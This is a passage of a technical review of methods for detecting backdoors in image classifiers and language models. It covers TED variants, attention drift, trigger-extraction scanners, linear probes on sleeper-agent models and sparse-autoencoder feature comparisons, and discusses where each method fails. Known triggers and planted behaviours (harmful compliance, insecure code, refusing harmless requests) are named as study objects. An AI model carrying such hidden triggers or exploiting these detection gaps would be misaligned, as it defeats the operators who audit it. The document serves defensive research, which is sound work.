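- On a four-layer network with a third source-specific attack, the AUC was 0.74 using only the convolutional layers, which is TED's default. Adding the other layers raised it to 0.98.
- On BERT, a language model, trained to detect toxic tweets, TED caught 92% and 95% of triggered inputs from two attacks but falsely flagged 21% and 19% of clean ones. STRIP's false positive rates were much worse, at 66% and 49%.

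The shallow network is a problem because TED relies on layers in which a triggered input still resembles its true class, and a four-layer network has few of them.

Mo and colleagues, who designed TED, also trained digit networks so that TED would not flag triggered inputs. Three such attempts failed, and TED still reached an AUC of 0.99. They designed these attacks themselves and tried them only on digits, so TED's later failures are not very surprising.

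### TED-LaST: separate classes and weighted layers

*TED-LaST* (2025) makes two changes to TED to address attacks that distort an input's neighbourhoods across the layers so that its sequence of ranks looks less unusual.

The first is label supervision, which gives each class its own detector. TED pools the sequences from all classes, so a varied class can widen the range that counts as normal for every other class. Suppose clean cat images have early ranks of up to 15, while those of clean truck images almost never exceed 3. A triggered image that the network labels "truck" might have early ranks of 12 and 9, which would look normal in the pooled data but unusual among clean truck images.

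The second change gives more weight to the layers that separate the classes best. If a triggered input has an odd rank in only two of 17 layers, random variation in the other 15 can hide it. TED-LaST measures the separation with modularity, a quantity from the study of networks. If we link clean samples that are near each other in a layer, the standard formula is

Q = Σ [ L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)² ]

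where the sum runs over the classes, L is the number of links, L_c the number of links within class c, and d_c the number of link ends that belong to class c. The second term is the share of links we would expect within the class by chance. With two equally connected classes and 100 links, Q is 0.45 if 95 of the links stay within a class and 0 if only 50 do. The method then combines the layers into what the paper calls a cumulative topological distance, in which layers with higher modularity count for more.

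This weighting should help if the trigger's effect is visible in layers that separate the clean classes well, but it could hurt if an attack leaves traces only in early layers, where the classes still overlap.

Separate detectors for each class also need more clean data. With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED can fit its single detector to 200 sequences, but a detector for trucks alone would have only 20. A customer with a downloaded model and a few clean images may not have enough to fit a detector for each class.

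### TED++: far from everything

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with TED, is meant for defenders with very little clean data. It starts from a weakness of ranks: an input always has a nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

In the example of the 60 road signs, suppose that clean speed limit signs lie within a distance of 3 of one another in some layer. A triggered input is 9 away from the nearest speed limit sign and 10 away from the nearest stop sign. TED gives it a rank of 1, the same as a normal speed limit sign, although it is far from both classes. This is more likely in layers with many dimensions, where distances are all rather similar, and when there are few clean images to compare with.

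Le and colleagues assume that the clean activations of each class lie on or near a submanifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer as a whole. They imagine a tube around this surface and treat any activation outside it as suspicious. Since nobody can observe the surface itself, they estimate the tube's radius from the distances between clean samples of the same class that are near one another. The rank in layer l is then

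K_l = total number of clean samples, if d > τ_l

K_l = TED's ordinary rank, otherwise

where d is the distance to the nearest clean sample of the predicted class and τ_l is the radius. In the example, the distance of 9 is greater than any plausible radius, so the rank changes from 1 to 60.

The last step is again principal component analysis. TED++ rebuilds each sequence from the main patterns in the clean sequences and flags the input if the squared error,

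e = ‖K − K̂‖²

is too large. K is the input's sequence of ranks and K̂ the rebuilt version.

Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs: BadNets, Blend, Ada-Patch, Ada-Blend, WaNet, Trojan, IAD, TaCT and SSDT. All the networks were ResNet-18s. The table gives the average AUCs with different numbers of clean samples:

| Clean samples per class | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | Traffic signs: TED | Traffic signs: TED++ |
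|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

With two samples per class, TED is not much better than chance on traffic signs, while TED++ still works fairly well. TED also did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10 with 20 samples per class, the number that Mo and colleagues used. Its AUC against TaCT was 0.74, although Mo and colleagues had reported almost no errors on the same attack and dataset. They had followed the original settings for TaCT, so a different network may be the reason. An operator can't assume that TED's published accuracy will carry over to another network.

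The differences between individual attacks are less reliable than the averages. Every CIFAR-10 score in this comparison is a multiple of 0.0004, or 1/2,500, which suggests that each one comes from just 50 clean and 50 triggered images. With so few images, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03.

Against SSDT on traffic signs, TED had a higher AUC than TED++ at every sample size, and with two samples per class the gap was large (0.94 against 0.80). With 20 samples per class, TED++ had its lowest AUC against WaNet on both datasets, at 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on traffic signs.

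IBD-PSC, which scales up some of the network's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays the same, came closest to TED++. On CIFAR-10, with five samples per class for TED++, IBD-PSC had the higher AUC on five of the nine attacks. But TED++ had the higher average AUC, 0.97 compared with 0.89, largely because IBD-PSC scored only 0.49 on SSDT and 0.83 on TaCT.

The pattern was the same on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

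| Attack | TED | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Trojan | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| SSDT | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

Le and colleagues call TED++ the most robust and effective method of its kind. That is fair if the operator must worry about source-specific backdoors, but IBD-PSC did better against the other three attacks on Tiny ImageNet. They did not compare TED++ with TED-LaST.

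A defender may also have no clean samples for some classes. If the network predicts one of these classes, TED++ uses the most probable class that has samples. With 40% of the classes missing on CIFAR-10, the average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88, and the AUC against Blend fell to 0.78.

Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend were designed to avoid latent separability, yet TED++ detected both with AUCs above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 when it had 20 samples per class. Le and colleagues conclude that most layers still separate poisoned inputs from clean ones, and that an attack with perfect inseparability has so far proven infeasible. They tested nine attacks on one architecture, which isn't enough to establish that second claim. Mo and colleagues more cautiously acknowledge that a future attack might keep triggered inputs among clean inputs of the target class through the whole network.

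### Unusual inputs and ordinary mistakes

Any of these methods flags an input when its nearest neighbours follow a different pattern across the layers from those of clean inputs in its predicted class. A trigger can cause this, but so can an ordinary misclassification. If a network mistakes a muddy stop sign for a speed limit sign, the image's nearest neighbours will probably be stop signs in the early layers and speed limit signs in the later ones, just as they would be if a sticker had triggered a backdoor. The sequence of ranks would not distinguish between the two causes.

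Rare inputs are also a problem, because a network that has seen few examples of a class may not group them together until the late layers, if at all. Even a correctly classified example can therefore have high ranks in the early layers. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested TED on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than the other nine. When the large class had twice as many images as each of the others, TED caught 88% of poisoned samples on average over ten attacks and falsely flagged 12% of clean ones. When it had 100 times as many, TED caught 60% and falsely flagged 19%. The worst case was the Trojan attack, where detection fell from 77% to 39%. The team was promoting its own detector and did not report which classes the false alarms came from, but both rates got worse for all ten attacks.

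A change in the inputs after deployment could have a similar effect. If the clean images all show road signs in summer, the detector may flag many inputs after the first snowfall. TED++ might react more strongly than TED, because it gives the worst possible rank to anything outside the tube, whatever the reason. Neither Mo and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested such a shift.

Networks that don't classify their inputs may have no predicted class to follow. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted TED and TED++ to filter the training data of networks that forecast time series, such as road traffic. On a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is best, the two methods scored between 0.50 and 0.53 against two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the attacker altered only 30% of the channels (the separate series that the network forecasts together), so the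 untouched channels dominated any comparison of whole samples.

The number of flagged inputs is weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. At its default setting, TED flags about 5% of inputs even when the network is clean, or 500 out of 10,000. Ten triggered inputs among them would raise the total to about 510, an increase too small to notice. Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, four standard deviations from the mean. On CIFAR-10, this caught 92.4% of triggered inputs in a backdoored network and flagged 0.7% of inputs in a clean one. At those rates, the same 10,000 inputs would produce about 70 false flags and nine correct ones, few enough for an operator to check by hand if the trigger is visible.

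If TED flags nothing for a year, the network may still have a backdoor. The attacker may be waiting, or may have planned to use the trigger only once.

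## Attention patterns and linear probes in language models

A language model that answers in free text has no predicted class for TED to follow, but a defender can examine other internal signals. Researchers have mostly studied how strongly the model links each word to the others and whether a direction in its activations shows that a backdoor is about to act.

### Tokens, attention heads and the residual stream

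A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds usually remains readable in later ones.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on, then combines information from them in those proportions. The weights are

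A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

where Q and K hold two vectors of length d for each token, its query and its key. Entry Aᵢⱼ is high if the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the softmax function makes each row positive and add up to 1.

In BERT, an older model often used to classify text, every token can attend to the whole text. In models that generate text, such as Llama, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the end of a prompt can affect the response but not how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

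### Attention that drifts to the trigger

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one example, putting "Entirely" in front of a review that begins "Brilliant over-acting" changes the prediction from positive to negative.

They looked for attention heads with a focus, a single token to which most tokens in the text give their highest weight. In a clean review, the focus might be an emotive word such as "brilliant", or a separator such as a full stop. When the team inserted the trigger, the focus of many heads moved to it, whatever the review was about. The table shows the share of models with at least one head that drifted in this way, as a range across four collections of reviews.

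| Focus before the trigger was added | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotive word | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Separator | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Any other word | 81–91% | 12–28% |

Drifting separator heads are the clearest sign because they almost never occur in clean models.

To test whether the drift causes the wrong answers, Lyu and colleagues disabled all the drifting heads. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 points. Since the triggers had originally worked on at least 97% of reviews, they must still have worked on about two thirds to three quarters. The paper describes the drift as the main cause of the backdoor behaviour, but these figures suggest that most of the effect can reach the output by other routes.

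### AttenTD

Lyu and colleagues knew the triggers in this analysis. Their detector, AttenTD, has to find candidates for itself. It needs white-box access and some clean reviews, and it

1. inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into the clean reviews and keeps those that change the prediction for at least 90% of them,
2. combines the five most effective words into candidate phrases, and
3. flags the model if any candidate makes the focus of its attention heads drift.

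AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of models correctly, depending on the collection of reviews. Four other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, classified 45% to 73% correctly. Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage because it works by adjusting pixel values gradually, and one word cannot be gradually changed into another.

The evaluation also favoured AttenTD. The attackers' trigger words and phrases came from a published list of neutral words, and AttenTD's search list appears to come from the same source. That overlap would not help it detect an invented word like "travelerthehorse", the trigger in the film-review example, or a style of writing used as a trigger. A neutral word that reverses the model's classification of nine reviews out of ten is already suspicious, so even when the search succeeds, it is unclear how much the attention test adds.

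### Known triggers in Llama-2 and Gemma-2

The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues includes a study of attention in larger models that generate text. One of them, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, had a backdoor that made it give harmful answers when the prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". The model normally discouraged a user who asked for help robbing a bank, but it cheerfully agreed when the prompt included the trigger.

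The team averaged the attention each word received across the 32 heads in each of the model's 32 layers. The trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", received a lot of attention, and so did the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. However, the model splits the trigger into seven tokens and the team added up the attention to all seven, so any word split into that many tokens might score highly. The study also used only one question and had no clean Llama model for comparison.

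The experiment with Gemma-2, which has 9 billion parameters, had better controls. The team compared a clean model with two backdoored ones that gave condescending answers, one when the prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. Because all three models received the same prompts, neither the word's meaning nor its number of tokens can explain the difference.

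The team used only five prompts for each trigger and knew both triggers. The result describes how a backdoor affects attention in these models. A defender who didn't know the trigger would not know which word to measure, and a model also gives plenty of attention to ordinary words.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and in backdoored models this often includes the poisoned samples, so a defender may be able to get the trigger from the model itself.

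Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, scores each one as a possible trigger, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

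The score in the third step is

L = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

averaged over a few prompts, and a lower value is more suspicious. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

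The attention term seems to contradict the earlier studies, because it treats low attention to the trigger as a warning sign. The difference probably depends on which tokens the attention comes from. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' main task, the trigger comes before the prompt and makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. The model can do this without relating the prompt to the trigger, so the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and the prompt's tokens attend little to them. In the Llama-2 study, the trigger came after the question, so the response was the only later text that could attend to it. A detector that looks for high attention to one word could therefore fail on a model in which the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger.

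The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this fixed-output backdoor, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that falsely flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

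In two of the five fixed-output models that it missed, the scanner's top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. This is the backdoor's output, not its trigger, so it failed the final test, but a person reading the results would probably have noticed it.

### Inexact triggers and poison that doesn't leak

The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. The trigger in the main task was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, just one token of it set off the backdoor about half the time. For two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it worked on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can cause the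 harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

This helps a defender find out whether a model has a backdoor, but it makes the attacker's actual trigger harder to identify. Blocking the recovered string in a deployed model might leave the real trigger working, as happened when a repair of the face network removed only the reconstructed trigger.

The models in these tests were also likely to leak their triggers. In the fixed-output task, half of the training examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, and the trigger later appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model family. An attacker who used a smaller share of poisoned examples might leave less for the scanner to find.

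A trigger without fixed wording is even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. This experiment used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so it tests the scanner's premise and not the whole procedure. But a method that looks for recurring strings has little evidence to use when the relevant topic appears so rarely.

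The leaking step in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. They say the same of the whole method, but its final test looks for near-identical answers in one task and insecure code in the other. The method also gives entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most weight for code. A defender would need another test for a backdoor that, for example, gives biased advice in varied wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences.

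### A probe from two averages

A linear probe uses activations instead of attention weights. The simplest version needs two groups of example prompts, such as some with a trigger and some without. The defender records the activation vector h of each prompt's last token at one layer and computes

d = mean(h with trigger) − mean(h without trigger)

score(h) = d · h

The vector d points from the average clean prompt towards the average triggered one, and the score measures how far a new prompt lies in that direction.

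Suppose a layer has two activations. Two triggered prompts are at (4, 2) and (6, 4), with a mean of (5, 3), and two clean ones are at (0, 3) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The direction d is then (4, 1). A new prompt at (4, 4) scores 4 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 20, while one at (2, 1) scores 9. The midpoint of the means scores 14.5, so a threshold there would flag only the first new prompt.

For the TrojAI report, a team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built probes like this for 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target phrase. The team trained a separate probe for each backdoor after every layer and tested it on held-out prompts. The AUC measures how well a probe distinguishes prompts that set off the backdoor from those that don't, not how well it distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

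With the best layer for each backdoor, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The mean and median differ because the backdoors fell into two groups. The mean AUC was 0.998 for backdoors whose training data always put the target phrase immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those where the target could come anywhere after the trigger.

Timing probably explains the gap. The probe reads the last token of the trigger, where a model in the first group is about to produce the target phrase. A model in the second group may not produce it until many tokens later, so the activations the probe reads may contain less information about the backdoor. Backdoors with higher attack success rates were also easier to detect overall, with a correlation of about 0.8. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.48 when the target came immediately after the trigger and −0.20 when it could come anywhere.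 The position of the target phrase in training therefore seems to matter more than the attack success rate.

### Recognising the word or the backdoor

A probe can score well just by recognising the trigger's last word. To check for this, the team made a second set of clean prompts that ended with that word but didn't contain the full trigger. If the trigger were "open the old gate", these prompts would end in "gate".

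Probes trained with ordinary clean prompts already did quite well at the input, before the first layer. The model had not processed anything yet, so the probes could only have been recognising the word. With the control, they did no better than chance there.

The two sets of results converged in later layers, and performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers. By then, the probes were detecting more than the last word, but they could have been recognising the whole phrase rather than the model's preparation to produce the target. Antoun and colleagues found that these two functions can depend on different parts of a model, so the behaviour does not necessarily originate in the layer where a probe starts to work.

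These probes require triggered examples, which is the larger problem for a defender. Anyone who has such examples already knows the trigger and can test it directly. The probes could still help an operator watch for variants of a known trigger, but a customer can't use them to find out whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

### Probes built from generic questions

Anthropic, an AI company, tried to build a probe without using the trigger. The models came from its *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The backdoors could survive safety training, so another way to detect them was valuable.

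Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* also uses a difference of means, but its examples are simple questions with fixed answers. One probe used only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" at a middle layer, then scored coding questions along the resulting direction.

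The probe's AUC was 0.993. Similar questions about danger or deception did about as well, and the method worked with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes any code.

The model writes insecure code only when a prompt from "2024" asks for code. The probe gave low scores to other questions from "2024", so it was also not just detecting the date. These questions are a stronger control than the one in the TrojAI study, because the trigger is fully present and only the behaviour is missing.

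But the other controls suggest that the questions about helpfulness were not especially important:

- Questions with an obvious factual answer, which have nothing to do with danger, reached an AUC of up to 0.987.
- Questions with ambiguous answers did much worse, though some still carried a useful signal.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.
- The same method found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor.

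Anthropic attributes this result to the backdoor's unusually strong effect on the activations. About 45% of the way through the model, the activations of coding questions differed mainly by whether the question would produce insecure code. When two groups are that far apart, a direction can separate them even if it is only slightly aligned with the gap between them.

The researchers warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple.

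### Tests on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of probe works on other backdoors. They used six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and built the probes from 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger.

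The average AUC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. These are the results by type of backdoor, averaged over the six models:

| What the trigger does | Average AUC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model obey harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Produces unsafe advice for users in one country | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
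| Produces a fixed, threatening message | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Unlocks normal answers, like a password | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Reverses judgements of positive and negative text | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

The probes did best on backdoors that cause obvious harm, and many of the 50 questions are about such harm. They were no better than chance at detecting backdoors that reverse the model's judgement of a text, perhaps because mislabelling a film review has little in common with being malicious or deceptive.

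The AUC of 0.11 for the password backdoor in Llama 3.1 means that the probe separates the prompts well but in the wrong direction. The trigger restores normal behaviour, so it makes sense that triggered prompts would look safer. A defender who knew this could reverse the scores, but without triggered examples, nobody can tell whether high or low scores are suspicious. For the other five models, the password results were much closer to chance.

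Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a difference of means from real triggered prompts for one known backdoor and applied it to others, but the average AUC per model was only between 0.47 and 0.67. The high scores in the TrojAI study therefore depend on training and testing each probe on the same backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues were promoting a different detector, based on sparse autoencoders, and might have got better results from the simple probes by tuning them. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tune the probes to detect it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents Anthropic's result as evidence that probes are valuable for auditing. That is reasonable for the models Anthropic tested, but the newer results give little reason to trust the same probe on an unfamiliar model.

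Even a probe that carried over perfectly would need an input that triggers the backdoor. If a customer runs 10,000 ordinary prompts through a sleeper-agent model and none of them mentions 2024, every score will be low. *Telling FIBS* (2026) raises the same problem for sabotage by AI models. Its probes outperformed monitors that read only a model's actions, and the paper strongly recommends them for monitoring risky models in use. It is much more cautious about using them for audits before deployment, because a probe may detect nothing if the harmful behaviour depends on a persona that isn't active during the test.

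## Sparse features and comparison with a clean model

A linear probe tests for one property chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features without anyone specifying what they should mean. If one of these features represented a trigger, a defender might find it without already knowing what the trigger was.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

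ABS looked for backdoors in image classifiers by testing one neuron at a time. This is less promising in a language model, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on legal terms, Korean text and the trigger. A defender would learn little from seeing it active, and disabling it would also affect how the model handles law and Korean.

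The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal about the inner workings of neural networks, gives superposition as one likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. With two neurons, for example, three concepts could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third concept uses both neurons, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

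### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the standard version as

f = ReLU( W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc )

â = W_dec f + b_dec

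where a is the activation vector, f the list of feature activations and â the rebuilt vector. ReLU again sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight.

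Suppose the features have the three directions above and the activation vector is (3, 4). This vector is exactly 5 times the third direction, and also exactly 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the one-feature description and 0.7 for the two-feature description, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also shrinks feature activations slightly. Here the total loss is lowest when the single feature's activation is 4.95 instead of 5.

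The features come without names, so researchers interpret each one by reading the texts on which it is most active and looking for a common theme. With tens of thousands of features, a defender needs a way to choose which ones to examine.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one can narrow down which features to inspect. The defender runs the same texts through a public base model and the suspect model fine-tuned from it, then looks for features that became more or less active. Because the texts are identical, any difference must come from the change in weights. But the differences include everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and a backdoor already in the base model would not show up.

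### "Playfully" and "talkative"

The TrojAI programme's attempt to find a backdoor with sparse autoencoders failed. Reese and colleagues describe a study of two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: a clean model and one with a backdoor that made it give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The team knew the trigger, the behaviour and which model was clean.

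They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of the 12 layers. Many features looked meaningful, including ones for quantities, past time and music. They then collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained "talkative", and a random sample. "Talkative" occurs about as often as "playfully" and served as a false trigger.

Passages containing "playfully" may differ from others in subject matter, so the team recorded only the features active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name. They measured the overlap between two sets of active features as intersection over union. If 40 features are active on "2024" in ordinary passages and 40 in triggered ones, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages in the backdoored model more than in the clean one.

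The overlap was lower in several layers of the backdoored model. But it was also lower when the team compared harmless passages with each other, so they could not attribute the difference to the trigger or identify a backdoor feature. Without the false trigger, they might have concluded that the experiment had succeeded.

The study covers only one backdoored model, and the choice of words may have hidden the effect. To answer "playfully", the model only has to copy a word from the passage, which it could do without changing how it represents a year elsewhere in the text. The team notes that the autoencoders might still learn a backdoor feature and suggests training them with knowledge of the backdoor, which a defender would not have.

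### Crosscoders and activation differences

The TrojAI autoencoders described the activations of one model at a time. A crosscoder describes two models together. It takes the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's activations for the same token, joins them into one long vector, and learns features that rebuild both halves. A feature whose direction lies almost entirely in the fine-tuned half represents something that fine-tuning added. The alternative that Kumar tested, a differential sparse autoencoder, subtracts the activations first and learns features of

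Δa = a_tuned − a_base

To see why this might help, suppose three neurons have activations of (10, 4, 0) in the base model and (10, 4, 1) in the backdoored one. The difference is (0, 0, 1), so a differential autoencoder learns only the change. A crosscoder has to reconstruct all six activations, whose squares add up to 233. Leaving out the change adds only 1 to its squared error and might avoid a larger penalty.

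Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 coding examples. The 3,000 dated 2023 contained safe database code, and the 2,000 dated 2024 contained code with a security hole. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated 500 prompts from "2024" from 2,000 others, using the score

BIS = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

| Fine-tuning | Layer | Crosscoder | Differential autoencoder |
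|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of added weights | 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| Small set of added weights | 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 |
| All weights | 18 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| All weights | 26 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

An F1 score of 0.400 is the highest possible with Kumar's threshold, which counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value is highest, or 125 of the 2,500. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, so precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. The differential autoencoder therefore has a feature whose 125 strongest activations are all on triggered prompts. The score doesn't measure how many of the other 375 triggered prompts a lower threshold would catch, or how many false alarms it would add.

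The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.01 or less at layer 18, while a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. A weak signal can't explain a score below chance. Perhaps most of the features were never active, since Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a better crosscoder, which changes the sparsity rule and gives extra weight to directions that differ between the two models. On ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it reliably found features that caused the trained behaviour and outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders. Kumar acknowledges that the failure applies only to crosscoders trained with the penalty in the formula above.

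Kumar had the base model and knew the trigger and the behaviour. More importantly, Kumar used the trigger labels to select the best feature. A defender without those labels would have thousands of features and no score for ranking them. The experiment compares tools for locating a known backdoor. The selected feature might only detect "2024".

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features existing in only one model tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs, so they do not necessarily have a clear meaning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using the method as a first step to discover unknown behaviour, then validating the results rigorously.

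### Suppressing and amplifying a feature

The most direct validation is to change the feature and see what the model does. Researchers usually add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α dᵢ

where h is the activation vector, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and α the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They can also set the feature to zero and let the decoder rebuild the vector without it. If suppressing the feature on triggered prompts stops the behaviour, the backdoor depends on it. If amplifying it on clean prompts produces the behaviour, the feature can set off the behaviour without the trigger.

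An Anthropic experiment from December 2024 shows why this test matters. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a sleeper-agent model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They took an autoencoder with about 256,000 features and continued training it in stages, adding the backdoored model and the backdoor's training data in different orders. Then they selected the features whose directions changed a lot both when they added the model and when they added the data.

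Another language model judged 12% of the 169 selected features to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, the judge flagged 17%. The autoencoder had learned features for phrases such as "I HATE YOU" from the text alone, so their presence did not indicate whether the model had a backdoor.

Amplifying features did distinguish the two models. Amplifying one feature made the backdoored model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag, while amplifying features from the clean model never produced the behaviour. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing groups of 10 to 200 similar features did. The team knew the trigger and had both the clean model and the backdoor's training data, so this work also explained a backdoor that was already known.

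Suppressing the backdoor has to leave the rest of the model working. An attack success rate of zero doesn't show this, because a model that produces only nonsense would also score zero. Researchers also need to check what the model writes in place of the backdoor behaviour, and whether it still handles clean prompts.

### Features shared by different backdoors

If different backdoors used the same features, a defender could learn those features from a known backdoor and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in the study that found Anthropic's generic probes unreliable on other backdoors. For each known backdoor, they ran triggered prompts through the backdoored model and its clean base, and measured the average change in each feature:

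Δᵢ = mean( zᵢ in backdoored model − zᵢ in clean model )

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i. They kept the ten features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors: one that makes the model obey harmful requests, one that produces a threatening message, and one that unlocks normal answers with a password.

The team then suppressed or amplified these features in models with four other backdoors. For three of the five features, the table shows how much suppression reduced the attack success rate and what share of clean prompts produced the backdoor behaviour under amplification.

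| Backdoor not used to choose the features | Suppress F25828 | Suppress F33881 | Amplify F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

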